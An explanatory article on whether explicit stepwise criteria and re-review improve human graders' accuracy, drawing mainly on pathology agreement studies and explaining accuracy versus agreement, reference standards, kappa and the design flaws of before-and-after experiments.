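# Do explicit stepwise criteria and re-review make human graders more accurate?

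## What does it mean for a human grader to be accurate?

Many decisions in medicine, education and technology depend on a person's judgment about which category something belongs in. Pathologists sort tissue samples into benign and malignant, radiologists read scans, teachers mark essays, reviewers rate the reliability of clinical trials, and annotators score the answers that language models write. All of them are graders (or readers, where they work from images), and each slide, scan, essay or answer is a case. Graders of every kind disagree with one another, often over identical evidence. Two common remedies are to write down what a grader must look for and in what order, and to have somebody examine the case again. Whether either remedy works depends on how success is defined, and researchers have measured at least two different things as success.

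In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 practising US pathologists to diagnose 60 slides each. Of the 27 who read slide 107, nine called it benign, a diagnosis that would send the patient home. Thirteen called it atypia, an abnormal growth that raises a woman's later risk of cancer. Five called it ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a preinvasive disease for which she may have surgery, radiation or hormonal therapy. We can't tell from their disagreement alone which diagnosis is right.

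Neither matched the study's reference diagnosis, which a panel of three experienced breast pathologists had set as atypia. Participants agreed with the panel in 75.3% of all 6,900 readings, but in only 48% of readings of cases the panel called atypia. But the panel's diagnoses were also judgements. Working independently, the three experts agreed unanimously on 180 of the 240 cases, and they settled the other 60 by discussion. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that pathology has no perfect gold standard, and that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

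### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of a grader's verdicts that match a reference standard, which is the set of answers researchers treat as correct. Agreement is how often graders give the same verdict. It is much easier to report than accuracy because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answers.

Graders can agree on every case and still get many of them wrong. Suppose a guideline classes a lesion as severe from 2 millimetres upwards, but two graders who trained in the same department both learned 3 millimetres. They measure 100 lesions accurately. Fifty are larger than 3 millimetres, 20 are smaller than 2, and 30 lie in between. The graders agree on all 100, but they misclassify the 30 in between as not severe, so their accuracy is 70%.

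Agreement between two graders limits how accurate they can be on average, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, every disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. Two graders who agree on 70 cases in 100 have therefore made at least 30 errors between them, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Even high agreement is compatible with almost any number of errors, because both graders can be wrong on the same case.

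Dental x-rays show how graders can agree and still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews the evidence on an inflammatory disease around the tips of tooth roots. When researchers compared single digital x-rays of human cadaver jaws with the tissue itself, readers of the x-rays caught 27% of the diseased roots. Two readers may agree closely about such an x-ray and still miss most of the disease because the image does not show it, so checking their agreement would not reveal the error.

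Written criteria give graders a common threshold, so they should raise agreement almost regardless of what the threshold is, but they raise accuracy only if the threshold is a good one. Re-review can also produce agreement without accuracy, because a colleague with the same training may confirm an error. Accuracy also gives all mistakes the same weight, even though readings that are too mild affect patients quite differently from readings that are too severe. Elmore and colleagues found that 35% of readings of the atypia slides were too mild and 17% were too severe.

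### Where the right answer comes from

For some cases, a later outcome can serve as the correct answer. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish breast pathologists read ten biopsies for which the researchers already had the later records. In each case, a further excision had proved benign and the next annual mammogram was normal. A later outcome does not depend on anybody's reading of the original slide, but it may answer a related but different question. A diagnosis of atypia is a statement about risk, so a benign excision does not prove that a pathologist who saw atypia in the first sample was mistaken. Treatment adds another problem, because once a surgeon removes a lesion, nobody can see what it would have become. Alkhattab and Bokhary make the same distinction in dentistry, where they count studies that label x-rays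 by the result of treatment three or nine years later as tests of prognosis, not of detection.

When waiting would not reveal the right answer, or would reveal it too late, researchers convene experts. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Almost half of those that reported the panel's size used just two people. Only 29 studies explained how they handled disagreements between experts. Some called in another expert, some took a majority vote, and one heart study counted the disease as absent. Sixty-seven of the studies left out some key information about the panel.

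The breast biopsy panel described in *Development of a Diagnostic Test Set to Assess Agreement in Breast Pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) is among the better documented ones. Each expert first read every slide without knowing the others' verdicts. Where they differed, all three looked again together at a microscope with several eyepieces, and a facilitator led them through the disputed features and diagnostic criteria until they reached consensus. The procedure was careful, but it favors the experts when they are compared with the participants, because each expert helped decide the final diagnosis. The experts' first readings matched that diagnosis 90.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the participants' readings.

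Panels have two further weaknesses. Experts with the same training may make the same errors, as the graders with the 3-millimetre threshold did. Researchers also usually require a yes or no, even when the experts are unsure. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation to show how this requirement can bias the accuracy a study reports.

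Researchers can also construct a case so that they know its quality in advance. They can drill a hole of known size in a bone before they x-ray it, or write a sound essay and then a second version with planted mistakes. They can then be certain only about what they built into the case. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that a defect of known geometry is not a diseased root. Similarly, a grader who finds every planted mistake in an essay may still judge ordinary bad writing poorly. A grader who marks an essay down for a real flaw that its writer never noticed will also be scored as wrong.

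A common problem in this work is incorporation bias, where the thing being tested has helped to produce the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* explains it with a broken finger. Suppose researchers want to know whether a hand x-ray predicts surgery, and they take the surgeon's decision as the right answer. The surgeon looked at the x-ray too, so the x-ray will seem more accurate than it is. The same paper finds this flaw in three studies of how well police evaluations detect drug impairment, in which a roadside sobriety test was both part of the evaluation and the proof of impairment. Hiding the test from the panel that sets the reference standard would avoid this bias, but the protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, notes that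 a panel without the scans may get the diagnosis wrong.

Suppose a panel diagnoses a disease using a checklist of three features, and an experimenter gives the same checklist to ordinary graders. Their verdicts will move towards the panel's, and their measured accuracy will rise even if the checklist describes the disease badly. Whether they have really become more accurate depends on what the category is. If the checklist defines the category, as a marking scheme defines a pass in an exam, then graders are accurate when they match the panel. If the category refers to something in the patient, the experiment has shown only that people can learn the checklist. Alkhattab and Bokhary make the corresponding distinction for x-rays, treating an expert's reading as an adequate reference for what the image shows but not for disease.

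The choice of reference standard can greatly affect measured accuracy. One family of commercial software for reading dental x-rays caught 92.3% of the disease when measured against two people's reading of the same x-rays. In a different study, which used an independent three-dimensional scan as the reference, it caught 47.9%, and human clinicians caught 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size and in patients, so the gap can't all be attributed to the reference standard.

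### Kappa, and why the mix of cases moves it

Some agreement is luck. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no cases. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave positive and negative verdicts at her usual rate without looking at the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

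Suppose two graders classify 100 cases. Both say positive on 40 and both say negative on 30. On 15 only the first says positive, and on the other 15 only the second does. They agree on 70 cases. Each grader says positive 55 times, so we would expect them to agree by chance on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%, of the cases. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. If they instead both said positive on 65 cases and both said negative on 5, with the same 30 disagreements, they would still agree on 70 cases, but chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to about 0.06.

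| | Balanced mix | Mostly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 65 |
| Both negative | 30 | 5 |
| Disagreements | 15 + 15 | 15 + 15 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50.5% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The graders still agree on 70% of cases, but kappa has fallen almost to zero. Because each grader now marks 80% of cases positive, they would agree on 68% by chance, only slightly less than the 70% observed.

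The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) used the records of two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), yet kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 passes and 26 failures and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

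The low figure reflects real disagreement about failures. Kowalska and colleagues also computed agreement separately for each verdict, and it was 94% for passes but only 22% for failures. The purpose of the examination was to exclude dogs, and the specialists could hardly agree on which ones to exclude. A low kappa in a lopsided sample can therefore indicate poor agreement on the rare category. However, one cannot safely compare kappas from studies with different mixes of cases, or rely on the customary labels ("slight", "moderate", "substantial"), whose boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Kappa also still measures only agreement, so the two graders with the 3-millimetre threshold would score a perfect 1.

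For numerical scores, such as marks out of 20, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than from graders disagreeing about the same case. It is close to 1 when graders give each case almost the same score. Like kappa, it depends on the sample, and it falls when the cases are all much alike.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

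A teacher who must pass or fail a school essay may make an overall judgement by reading it through and deciding whether, as a whole, it deserves a pass. Her judgement may rest on long experience and definite reasons, but she does not have to score those reasons separately or even state them.

Her school may instead give her explicit criteria, written definitions of each feature she must judge. One might require the essay to state a position in its opening paragraph. Another might require it to support each claim with evidence from the text, and the school would define what counts as evidence. If the criteria carry points or levels, the list is a rubric. The teacher now has to consider each feature, but she may still be free to decide how to combine them, so two teachers who agree on every feature may reach different verdicts.

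Stepwise criteria fix the order of the questions a grader asks and the rule that turns the answers into a verdict. For example, a teacher might first fail any essay that doesn't address the question set, then count the claims backed by evidence in the rest and pass an essay only if it has at least three. Any disagreement between two teachers must then come from one of these steps, where somebody can find it. But teachers must follow the rule even when they can see that an essay with two superb arguments is better than one with three dull ones.

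A list of categories to tick is none of these things. The pathologists in the breast study filled in a standard form, but the researchers gave them no diagnostic definitions and asked them to read as they would in their own practice. Their 75.3% therefore reflects overall judgement, or at least whatever private criteria each pathologist used.

### Four ways to look again

Re-review is any further examination of a case, and its results depend a good deal on who does it and what that person knows. In the simplest version, the same grader examines the case again. She may notice a lapse of attention or a box ticked by mistake, but she is unlikely to notice that her threshold is wrong, because she will apply the same one again.

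A blind second grader, who does not know the first verdict, gives an independent opinion and may have different training. A grader who knows the first verdict may drift towards it, but blinding can also withhold useful information. MDedge quotes a doctor named Guo on second opinions in suspected melanoma, a skin cancer. He says that pathologists who read the first report are mostly unaware that it may bias them, but that the report sometimes contains critical information, and he would decide case by case whether to read it.

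Adjudication sends a case to a further grader only when the earlier ones disagree. This saves expert time, but it cannot correct errors that the earlier graders share. In the example of the 3-millimetre threshold, the two graders never disagree, so an adjudicator would receive no cases and correct none of the 30 mistakes.

Discussion among graders, like the breast biopsy panel's at its shared microscope, can bring out a feature that only one person noticed or show that two people were using a word differently. But the graders' judgments are then no longer independent. If the group adopts the view of its most senior or most confident member, agreement will necessarily reach 100%, and an outside reference standard would be needed to tell whether accuracy had changed.

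### Before-and-after experiments and their hazards

A common way to test written criteria is to have graders classify a set of cases in their own way, then give them the criteria and have them classify the same cases again. *Utility and appropriateness of the fatty liver inhibition of progression (FLIP) algorithm* (2014) did this with pathologists and 40 liver biopsies. Each grader is compared with herself, so differences in skill between graders don't affect the comparison, and a few graders can produce a clear result. However, the criteria are not the only thing that changes between the two rounds.

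Graders have also had practice by the second round. They know the form and the range of cases in the set, so they may have improved without any help from the criteria. The second round is itself a re-review, so separating the effect of the criteria from the effect of a second look requires a factorial design, in which some graders get the criteria, some get a second look, some get both and some get neither.

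Memory can also distort a comparison between readings. A grader who recognises a slide may repeat her old verdict, which would hide a real gain. If she has learned the correct diagnosis in the meantime, she will show a gain that the criteria didn't cause. Even if she doesn't remember her verdict, having read the case before may make her work faster, feel more confident and find the case easier (Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, 2023, *Do Physicians Remember Cases*).

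The usual precaution is a gap between the rounds, known as a washout period. Among the studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, the gap ranged from one week to six months, and four studies had none. In those four, the readers revised their first answers after seeing the software's.

A crossover design deals with practice more directly. In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, 38 specialists assessed images of the cervix twice, six weeks apart. One group saw the patients' cell-test results only in the first round and the other group only in the second, so any benefit of practice applied to both conditions. This design works for information that researchers can withhold again, but it works badly for criteria because graders cannot unlearn them. For criteria, the better safeguard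 is a comparison group that grades everything twice without ever receiving them.

The choice of cases can also distort measured accuracy. Researchers favor hard cases for good reasons. Oster and colleagues put extra atypia and DCIS into the breast set because disagreement there affects treatment, and because rare diagnoses otherwise yield too few readings for firm statistics. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. With a more ordinary mix of 65% benign, 7% atypia, 5% DCIS and 23% invasive cancer, the participants' overall accuracy would be about 86% instead of 75.3%, if their success rate within each category stayed the same. Criteria that help mainly with atypia could then improve the total much less, so a gain measured on the hard set would overstate what a hospital could expect.

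Selection distorts results more when researchers choose cases because earlier graders had trouble with them. The ten British and Irish biopsies were included in their study because local reviewers had not reached consensus. Some such cases are hard for everyone, but others were selected because of chance errors, and results on those will improve at the next reading even without any intervention. Suppose a grader errs at random on one case in five. If she regrades only the cases she got wrong, her accuracy on them will rise from zero to about 80% without criteria, training or any improvement in her skill.

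## Do stepwise criteria make pathologists more accurate?

Liver pathologists have tested a stepwise procedure in a before-and-after experiment on diagnosing fatty liver disease. Many people who drink little alcohol have fat in their liver cells. In some, the fat does little harm, and pathologists call the condition simple fatty liver. In others, the tissue is also inflamed and some of the liver cells are swollen. This more dangerous condition, nonalcoholic steatohepatitis, can progress to scarring and cirrhosis. Pathologists have to tell the two apart under a microscope, and they often disagree because they differ in what they need to see before they diagnose steatohepatitis.

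### The fatty liver experiment

In *Utility and appropriateness of the fatty liver inhibition of progression (FLIP) algorithm*, Pierre Bedossa and the FLIP consortium, a European group of pathologists, had two groups, one of liver specialists and one of general pathologists, classify 40 liver biopsies. Everyone first classified the biopsies from their own experience, then classified the same slides with the stepwise FLIP algorithm, without seeing their earlier answers. Bedossa's later slide presentation, *The Burden of NASH in Pathology*, adds the size of each group and the number of biopsies on which all its members agreed.

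| | Six liver specialists | Ten general pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference | 77% → 97% | 42% → 75% |
| Kappa | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.35 → 0.61 |
| Biopsies with full agreement | 26 → 34 of 40 | 18 → 34 of 40 |

The general pathologists gained more, but with the algorithm they did only about as well as the specialists had without it. The published paper gives their final kappa as 0.61, while the slides give 0.70. Bedossa does not explain the difference, and the paper's figure is safer because it was peer-reviewed.

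It is also unclear what the percentages measure. They correspond closely to 31, 39, 17 and 30 biopsies out of 40, so the researchers may have compared each group's collective verdict with the reference instead of averaging over individual readings. That would help explain how the specialists matched the reference 97% of the time with a kappa of only 0.66. It would also mean that a pathologist working alone would probably match the reference less often than the table shows.

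Some of the new agreement was on diagnoses that were wrong by the study's own reference standard. If the general pathologists failed to match the reference on ten biopsies and disagreed among themselves on only six, then all ten pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis on at least four. If the 75% refers to individual readings instead, the minimum rises to five, because at least one pathologist must have matched the reference on every biopsy where they split between the two diagnoses.

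### From three features to a diagnosis

*Histopathological algorithm and scoring system for evaluation of liver lesions* (2012) describes how Bedossa and other colleagues built the algorithm from the biopsies of 679 obese patients. A pathologist who uses it grades steatosis, ballooning and lobular inflammation separately. Steatosis is fat in the liver. Ballooning is an injury in which liver cells become round and pale and may swell. Lobular inflammation means clusters of inflammatory cells inside the lobules, the small units that make up the liver.

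The levels below follow two sources. De Lorenzo, Tovoli and colleagues (2020) applied the algorithm in a study of bile duct cancer, *Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis as a Risk Factor for Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma*. The LITMUS Histopathology Group's *Non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD)* is an atlas for pathologists.

| Grade | Steatosis (share of liver cells with fat) | Ballooning | Inflammation (clusters per lobule) |
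|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | Normal cells, or rounded cells that are not pale | None |
| 1 | 5–33% | Clusters of round, pale cells of normal size | Fewer than two |
| 2 | 34–66% | The same, with at least one cell twice the normal size | More than two |
| 3 | Over 66% | – | – |

If the steatosis grade is 0, the biopsy doesn't show fatty liver and the pathologist stops there. If there is fat, the diagnosis is steatohepatitis when the grades for ballooning and inflammation are both at least 1, which is the case in four of the nine possible combinations. Otherwise it is simple fatty liver. The pathologist also records scarring, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two diagnoses.

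Suppose a pathologist examines a biopsy with fat in 20% of the liver cells. She grades steatosis as 1. She then finds a cluster of round, pale cells, one of them twice the normal size, so she grades ballooning as 2. Each lobule contains about one cluster of inflammatory cells, so she grades inflammation as 1. Because all three grades are at least 1, she diagnoses steatohepatitis.

A colleague looks at the same slide and thinks the cells are round but not really pale. He has to record ballooning as 0, so his diagnosis is simple fatty liver. The two still disagree on the diagnosis, but when they compare their forms they will find they differ only on the colour of a few cells.

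The inflammation grades leave out lobules with exactly two clusters, because grade 1 means fewer than two and grade 2 means more than two. This can't change the diagnosis, because either grade counts as inflammation, but it can change the activity score, which measures severity by adding the grades for inflammation and ballooning.

### Where the reference diagnoses came from

In their abstract, Bedossa and the consortium compare the pathologists with a "reference evaluation" but do not say who made it or whether those people used the algorithm. The accuracy claim depends heavily on how the reference was made. If it came from the algorithm, the experiment shows only that the pathologists could learn the algorithm. If experts reached the reference diagnoses by overall judgement, before anybody applied the algorithm, the gain would be more impressive, because a short list of features would have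 led general pathologists towards conclusions that experts had reached in another way.

Even then, the experts might not have been independent of the algorithm. According to *Clinical Interest of Serum Alpha-2 Macroglobulin, Apolipoprotein A1, and Haptoglobin*, a consortium of eight pathologists developed it. Brunt's (2016) review of the competing grading systems, *Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, identifies the consortium's pathologists as the specialist group in the experiment. Their 97% therefore mainly reflects how consistently people can apply a tool that they or their close colleagues designed. The general pathologists' improvement from 42% to 75% is a better guide to what other hospitals could expect.

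The experiment also had no group that read the biopsies twice without the algorithm, so rereading alone may account for part of the gain. It probably doesn't account for most of the gain in the general group, because rereading slides without feedback could hardly have taught those pathologists the threshold used for the reference diagnoses.

A reference standard that didn't depend on microscopy would be more convincing. *Clinical validation of the FLIP algorithm and the SAF score* (2020) still described the clinical relevance of the existing classifications as undetermined, and aimed to compare the algorithm's results with patients' clinical data. De Lorenzo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They applied the algorithm to liver tissue from patients who had had surgery for bile duct cancer. Those with steatohepatitis survived for a median of 38.5 months, compared with 48.1 months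 for patients with neither steatohepatitis nor any other known risk factor for the cancer. The category therefore seems clinically relevant. But nobody in that study diagnosed the same tissue from experience alone, so we can't tell whether the algorithm identified those patients any better than ordinary judgement would have.

### Breast lesions with and without shared criteria

Breast pathologists have a similar difficulty with overgrowths of cells lining the milk ducts. They have to distinguish ordinary overgrowth (hyperplasia) from atypical hyperplasia, and atypical hyperplasia from carcinoma in situ. Two studies from the early 1990s seem to show how much criteria matter. *Treinamento e critérios padronizados aprimoram o diagnóstico de lesões pré-malignas da mama*, a Brazilian study of the same problem by Salles, Gouvêa and colleagues, summarises both.

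In a study Juan Rosai reported in 1991, five experienced breast pathologists diagnosed 17 such lesions without shared criteria. They did not all agree on any lesion. Four of the five agreed on three lesions, and on six the diagnoses ranged from harmless hyperplasia to carcinoma in situ. One pathologist leaned towards mild diagnoses and another towards severe ones.

A year later, Schnitt and colleagues gave six pathologists written criteria and example images before they diagnosed 24 lesions. All six agreed on 14 of the lesions (58%), and at least four agreed on 22. No pathologist consistently gave more or less severe diagnoses than the others.

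The difference between 0% and 58% may not be due entirely to the criteria, because different people read different slides in the two studies. Rosai titled his paper "Borderline epithelial lesions of the breast", and a set of borderline lesions will produce less agreement than a set that includes textbook examples. Schnitt's pathologists may also have had more similar training.

Full agreement is also very sensitive to how often each pathologist gives the most common diagnosis. If six pathologists each independently give it 80% of the time, all six will give it on about 26% of lesions. At 90%, all six will give it on about 53%. A modest difference in the difficulty of the cases could therefore look like a large effect.

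In a third study, *Interobserver reproducibility of the Lagios nuclear grading system*, six pathologists received written criteria and 12 training slides, then met to go over the criteria before grading 125 carcinomas in situ. They had at least as much preparation as Schnitt's group, yet all six agreed on only 35% of the cases. This doesn't contradict Schnitt's result, because they were grading cancers rather than separating cancer from hyperplasia. But it shows that agreement depends heavily on the task, and that Schnitt's 58% doesn't hold for criteria in general. Neither Rosai's results nor Schnitt's include a comparison with a reference standard, so they measure agreement, not accuracy.

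### The same pathologists before and after

Salles and colleagues avoided the problem of different readers by testing the same five Brazilian community pathologists twice. In 2005, the pathologists diagnosed 15 breast lesions using their own laboratories' criteria. In 2007, they received a tutorial with written definitions and pictures, and diagnosed the same 15 lesions again, mixed with six new ones. They had to choose between atypical hyperplasia, carcinoma in situ, and carcinoma in situ with microinvasion, in which a few cancer cells have broken out of the duct.

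The reference diagnoses came from David Page, an American specialist in breast pathology. All five pathologists agreed with Page more in 2007 than in 2005, measured by a kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements. Their kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.40 in 2005. The abstract by Salles and colleagues gives a 2007 range of 0.42 to 0.80, but their results include a kappa of 0.39 for one pathologist.

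Salles and colleagues also print every diagnosis, so anyone can count the matches. On the 15 lesions that the pathologists read twice, they matched Page in 45 of 75 readings (60%) in 2005 and in 58 of 75 (77%) in 2007. On the six new lesions, they matched him in 23 of 30 readings (also 77%). Memory of particular slides is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although the new lesions may have been easier.

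The pathologists became more accurate without becoming unanimous more often. In each round, all five gave the same diagnosis on three of the 15 lesions. In 2005, they all called one of those three atypical hyperplasia, while Page called it carcinoma in situ. After the tutorial, three of the five changed their diagnosis to carcinoma in situ, which lowered agreement on that lesion but corrected a mistake all five had made.

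The criteria helped some pathologists more than others. In 2005, one pathologist diagnosed microinvasion in six of the 15 lesions, although Page found it in none. In 2007, the same pathologist diagnosed it in only one, and agreed with Page on 12 lesions, up from six. That increase accounts for almost half of the group's gain. Another pathologist diagnosed atypical hyperplasia in seven of the 15 lesions before the tutorial and six after it, although Page found it in two.

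There are several reasons to discount these gains somewhat. Page had helped write the tutorial's criteria and also set the reference, so the pathologists were learning to apply his definitions. The participants' own laboratories had sent out the lesions for a second opinion, so some participants may have learned the consultant's answer. Cases sent out this way are also likely to include some chance errors that would disappear on rereading. Two years of ordinary practice also separated the rounds.

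### Criteria that the graders write themselves

Shah, Leandro and colleagues (2016) tried a more elaborate programme with prostate biopsies. Eight pathologists classified 71 biopsies that contained a small group of suspicious glands as benign, atypical or cancerous. They then agreed on the features relevant to a diagnosis of cancer, reviewed the literature, and examined a different set of slides together at a microscope. Finally, they reclassified the original 71 biopsies. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.59.

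The joint session sensibly used different slides, so the pathologists could not simply settle the test cases among themselves. The programme seems to have removed a difference of opinion between the five pathologists with specialist training in urological pathology and the three without it. Before the programme, kappa was 0.43 among the specialists, 0.38 among the others and 0.36 among all eight, which suggests that the two groups disagreed with each other more than they did internally. Afterwards, it was 0.56 among the specialists, 0.58 among the others and 0.59 among all eight.

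But Shah and colleagues report no reference standard, so their result does not directly measure accuracy. The list of features also came with teaching and hours at a shared microscope, so we can't tell how much the list itself contributed.

### How criteria change a verdict

Written criteria can direct a pathologist's attention, set the thresholds for each feature and the rule for combining features, and supply a default for doubtful cases. The experiments above changed several of these at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed. But the four affect accuracy differently, and there is some separate evidence about each.

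A pathologist who has to grade every feature is less likely to overlook one. A pathologist who notices a lot of fat might otherwise form an impression of the biopsy without searching properly for ballooned cells, which can be scarce. The LITMUS atlas also specifies that pathologists should judge fat at low magnification over the whole section, and count inflammatory clusters at 20× without picking out the worst area. This kind of guidance should improve accuracy whenever an error comes from an incomplete search. It doesn't help when two pathologists have both seen a feature but disagree about whether it is severe enough to count.

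To be more accurate, pathologists need a common threshold. In *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease*, pathologists at individual hospitals diagnosed steatohepatitis in 54% of 150 patients, while two central specialists diagnosed it in only 34%. The specialists also gave lower grades for fat, inflammation, ballooning and scarring. Careless errors would go in both directions, so the hospitals and the specialists were probably applying different thresholds. The general pathologists in the FLIP experiment may have had the same problem. They agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing, but they matched the reference less often than if they had chosen between the two diagnoses at random.

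A threshold is useful only if it is specific. An older system, the NAFLD Activity Score, requires pathologists to distinguish "few" ballooned cells from "many". When they used it in *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation of Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, the intraclass correlation was 0.65 for fat, which they grade by percentage, and 0.01 for ballooning. The FLIP consortium's wording, "at least twice the size" of a normal cell, gives pathologists something to measure. In the FLIP experiment, kappa for the activity score, which includes ballooning, was 0.75 among the specialists and 0.68 among the general pathologists. The two studies used different biopsies and different statistics, so the contrast is only suggestive.

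The Brazilian study also uses size to help distinguish carcinoma in situ from atypical hyperplasia. Atypical cells count as carcinoma in situ if they completely fill two ducts and together measure more than 2 to 3 millimetres. The pathologists mistook carcinoma in situ for atypical hyperplasia in 16 readings of the 15 repeated lesions before the tutorial and in seven afterwards.

Pathologists may also combine the features differently. In an extreme example from *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, some British and Irish experts treated a loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia, while others treated it as a sign that atypia was absent. Looking more carefully would only have made each side more confident. A written rule would at least settle whether the feature counts for or against atypia.

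The rule has to be exact, because a slight difference in paraphrase can change a diagnosis. Brunt describes the FLIP rule as requiring an activity score of at least 2, with ballooning of at least 1. A biopsy with ballooning of 2 and no inflammation meets her version but counts as simple fatty liver in the consortium's, so the diagnosis changes for one of the nine combinations of ballooning and inflammation grades.

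A fixed rule can also leave out information that an experienced pathologist would use. Brunt, who devised an earlier grading system, objects that the FLIP algorithm oversimplifies. A patient with some ballooning but no inflammation may be recovering from steatohepatitis, but the algorithm groups the biopsy with simple fatty liver. The algorithm also ignores where in the lobule the damage lies, which pathologists usually consider.

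Her best evidence comes from 976 biopsies scored with the NAFLD Activity Score, which adds up the grades for fat, inflammation and ballooning. A total of 5 or more usually goes with steatohepatitis, but 7% of the biopsies that pathologists had judged not to be steatohepatitis also reached it. A biopsy with severe fat (3) and moderate inflammation (2) scores 5 without any ballooning. When researchers put the score and the pathologists' overall diagnosis into one statistical model, only the diagnosis was still associated with two measures of insulin resistance, a metabolic problem that underlies the disease, so the pathologists had evidently noticed something that the sum missed. The FLIP rule is less exposed to this objection because it requires every feature to be present, so a lot of fat can't make up for missing ballooning. But it would need a comparable test against overall judgement to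 show that it loses nothing important.

Finally, criteria can tell pathologists what to do when they remain unsure. The British and Irish paper identifies only one study, by O'Malley and colleagues in 2006, in which pathologists reached excellent agreement on flat epithelial atypia, a subtle abnormality of the breast ducts. Participants in that study had received a written summary of the criteria, a tutorial, and an instruction to classify doubtful cases as "not atypical". The 13 British and Irish experts had no such preparation, and their initial kappa on ten difficult cases was 0.22.

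A default answer for doubtful cases can make pathologists agree more often without making them better at reading the tissue. Suppose two pathologists are unsure about 100 lesions, of which 20 are atypical. If they guess at random, they will agree on about 50, and each will be right about 50 times. If both follow the default and answer "not atypical", they will agree on all 100 and be right about 80. If 80 of the lesions were atypical instead, they would still agree on all 100 but be right about only 20. The default improves agreement in either case, but it improves accuracy only if it is the right answer for most of the doubtful cases.

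Under the instruction in the 2006 study, every mistake about a doubtful case would also be a missed case of atypia. In Britain, a woman with flat epithelial atypia has more tissue removed and, if no cancer is found, a mammogram every year for five years. A woman without atypia returns to routine screening if her scans fit the pathologist's findings. Mistakes about doubtful cases would therefore send women with atypia back to routine screening, but no woman would have an unnecessary procedure because her pathologist was unsure.

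Other criteria have less obvious defaults. The FLIP algorithm counts cells as normal if they are round but not pale, or pale but not round. The criteria given to the Brazilian pathologists classify a lesion with some but not all of the features of carcinoma in situ as atypical hyperplasia. Both rules put incomplete cases in the milder category. A pathologist who used to give such cases the more serious diagnosis will agree more with colleagues after learning the rule, whether or not the milder diagnosis is right for the patient.

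## Why do written criteria sometimes fail to improve agreement among pathologists?

In *An international inter-rater agreement study in the challenging diagnosis of squamous dysplasia* (2025), ten pathologists from several countries classified 75 biopsies for squamous dysplasia, an abnormality of the cells lining the oesophagus that can turn into cancer. To improve their agreement, they met to refine the diagnostic criteria, then classified the same biopsies again after a gap of more than four weeks, this time with an illustrated atlas. Their agreement did not improve, with a kappa of 0.35 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. The prostate pathologists in Shah and colleagues' study prepared in much the same way, but their agreement improved considerably.

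The oesophagus pathologists could call a biopsy negative, indefinite, low-grade or high-grade, and after the meeting they seem to have diagnosed low-grade dysplasia more readily. The number of biopsies that at least six of the ten called negative fell from 27 in the first round to 20 in the second, while the number called low-grade rose from 6 to 11. But overall agreement did not improve. At least six pathologists gave the same diagnosis for 51 biopsies in the first round and 49 in the second. The researchers compared the pathologists only with one another, so the extra low-grade diagnoses may have been corrections or new mistakes.

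### Repeated feedback

Although one meeting may be too little to improve agreement, repeated feedback can also fail. In *International variation in histologic grading is large* (Furness, Taub and Assmann, 2003), pathologists throughout Europe graded kidney transplant biopsies with the Banff classification, an established system. They worked through 14 small groups of cases and received individual feedback, as numbers or graphs, after each group. Their agreement did not detectably improve.

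Kappa was also lower for every feature than in any earlier published study. Furness and colleagues point out that researchers usually test a grading system on a few pathologists who have trained or worked together. Some of the agreement in those studies probably came from that shared training, which a pathologist in another country can't get from reading the criteria.

Nationwide feedback to Dutch laboratories had mixed results. For *Grading variation in 2,934 patients with ductal carcinoma in situ*, van Dooijeweert, van Diest and colleagues (2020) sent laboratories a report comparing their use of grades I, II and III with that of other laboratories. In the year before the reports, the share of lesions that a laboratory placed in grade II ranged from 9% to 83% across 31 laboratories. The following year it ranged from 10% to 62%, but the range for grade I widened from 0–21% to 3–30%.

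After adjustment for tumour size and type of surgery, a laboratory's odds of calling a lesion high-grade ranged from 0.39 to 3.69 times those of a typical laboratory, about as wide a spread as before. Each laboratory graded lesions from its own patients, so these figures measure agreement only indirectly. The most extreme laboratory would also probably have moved towards the average without feedback.

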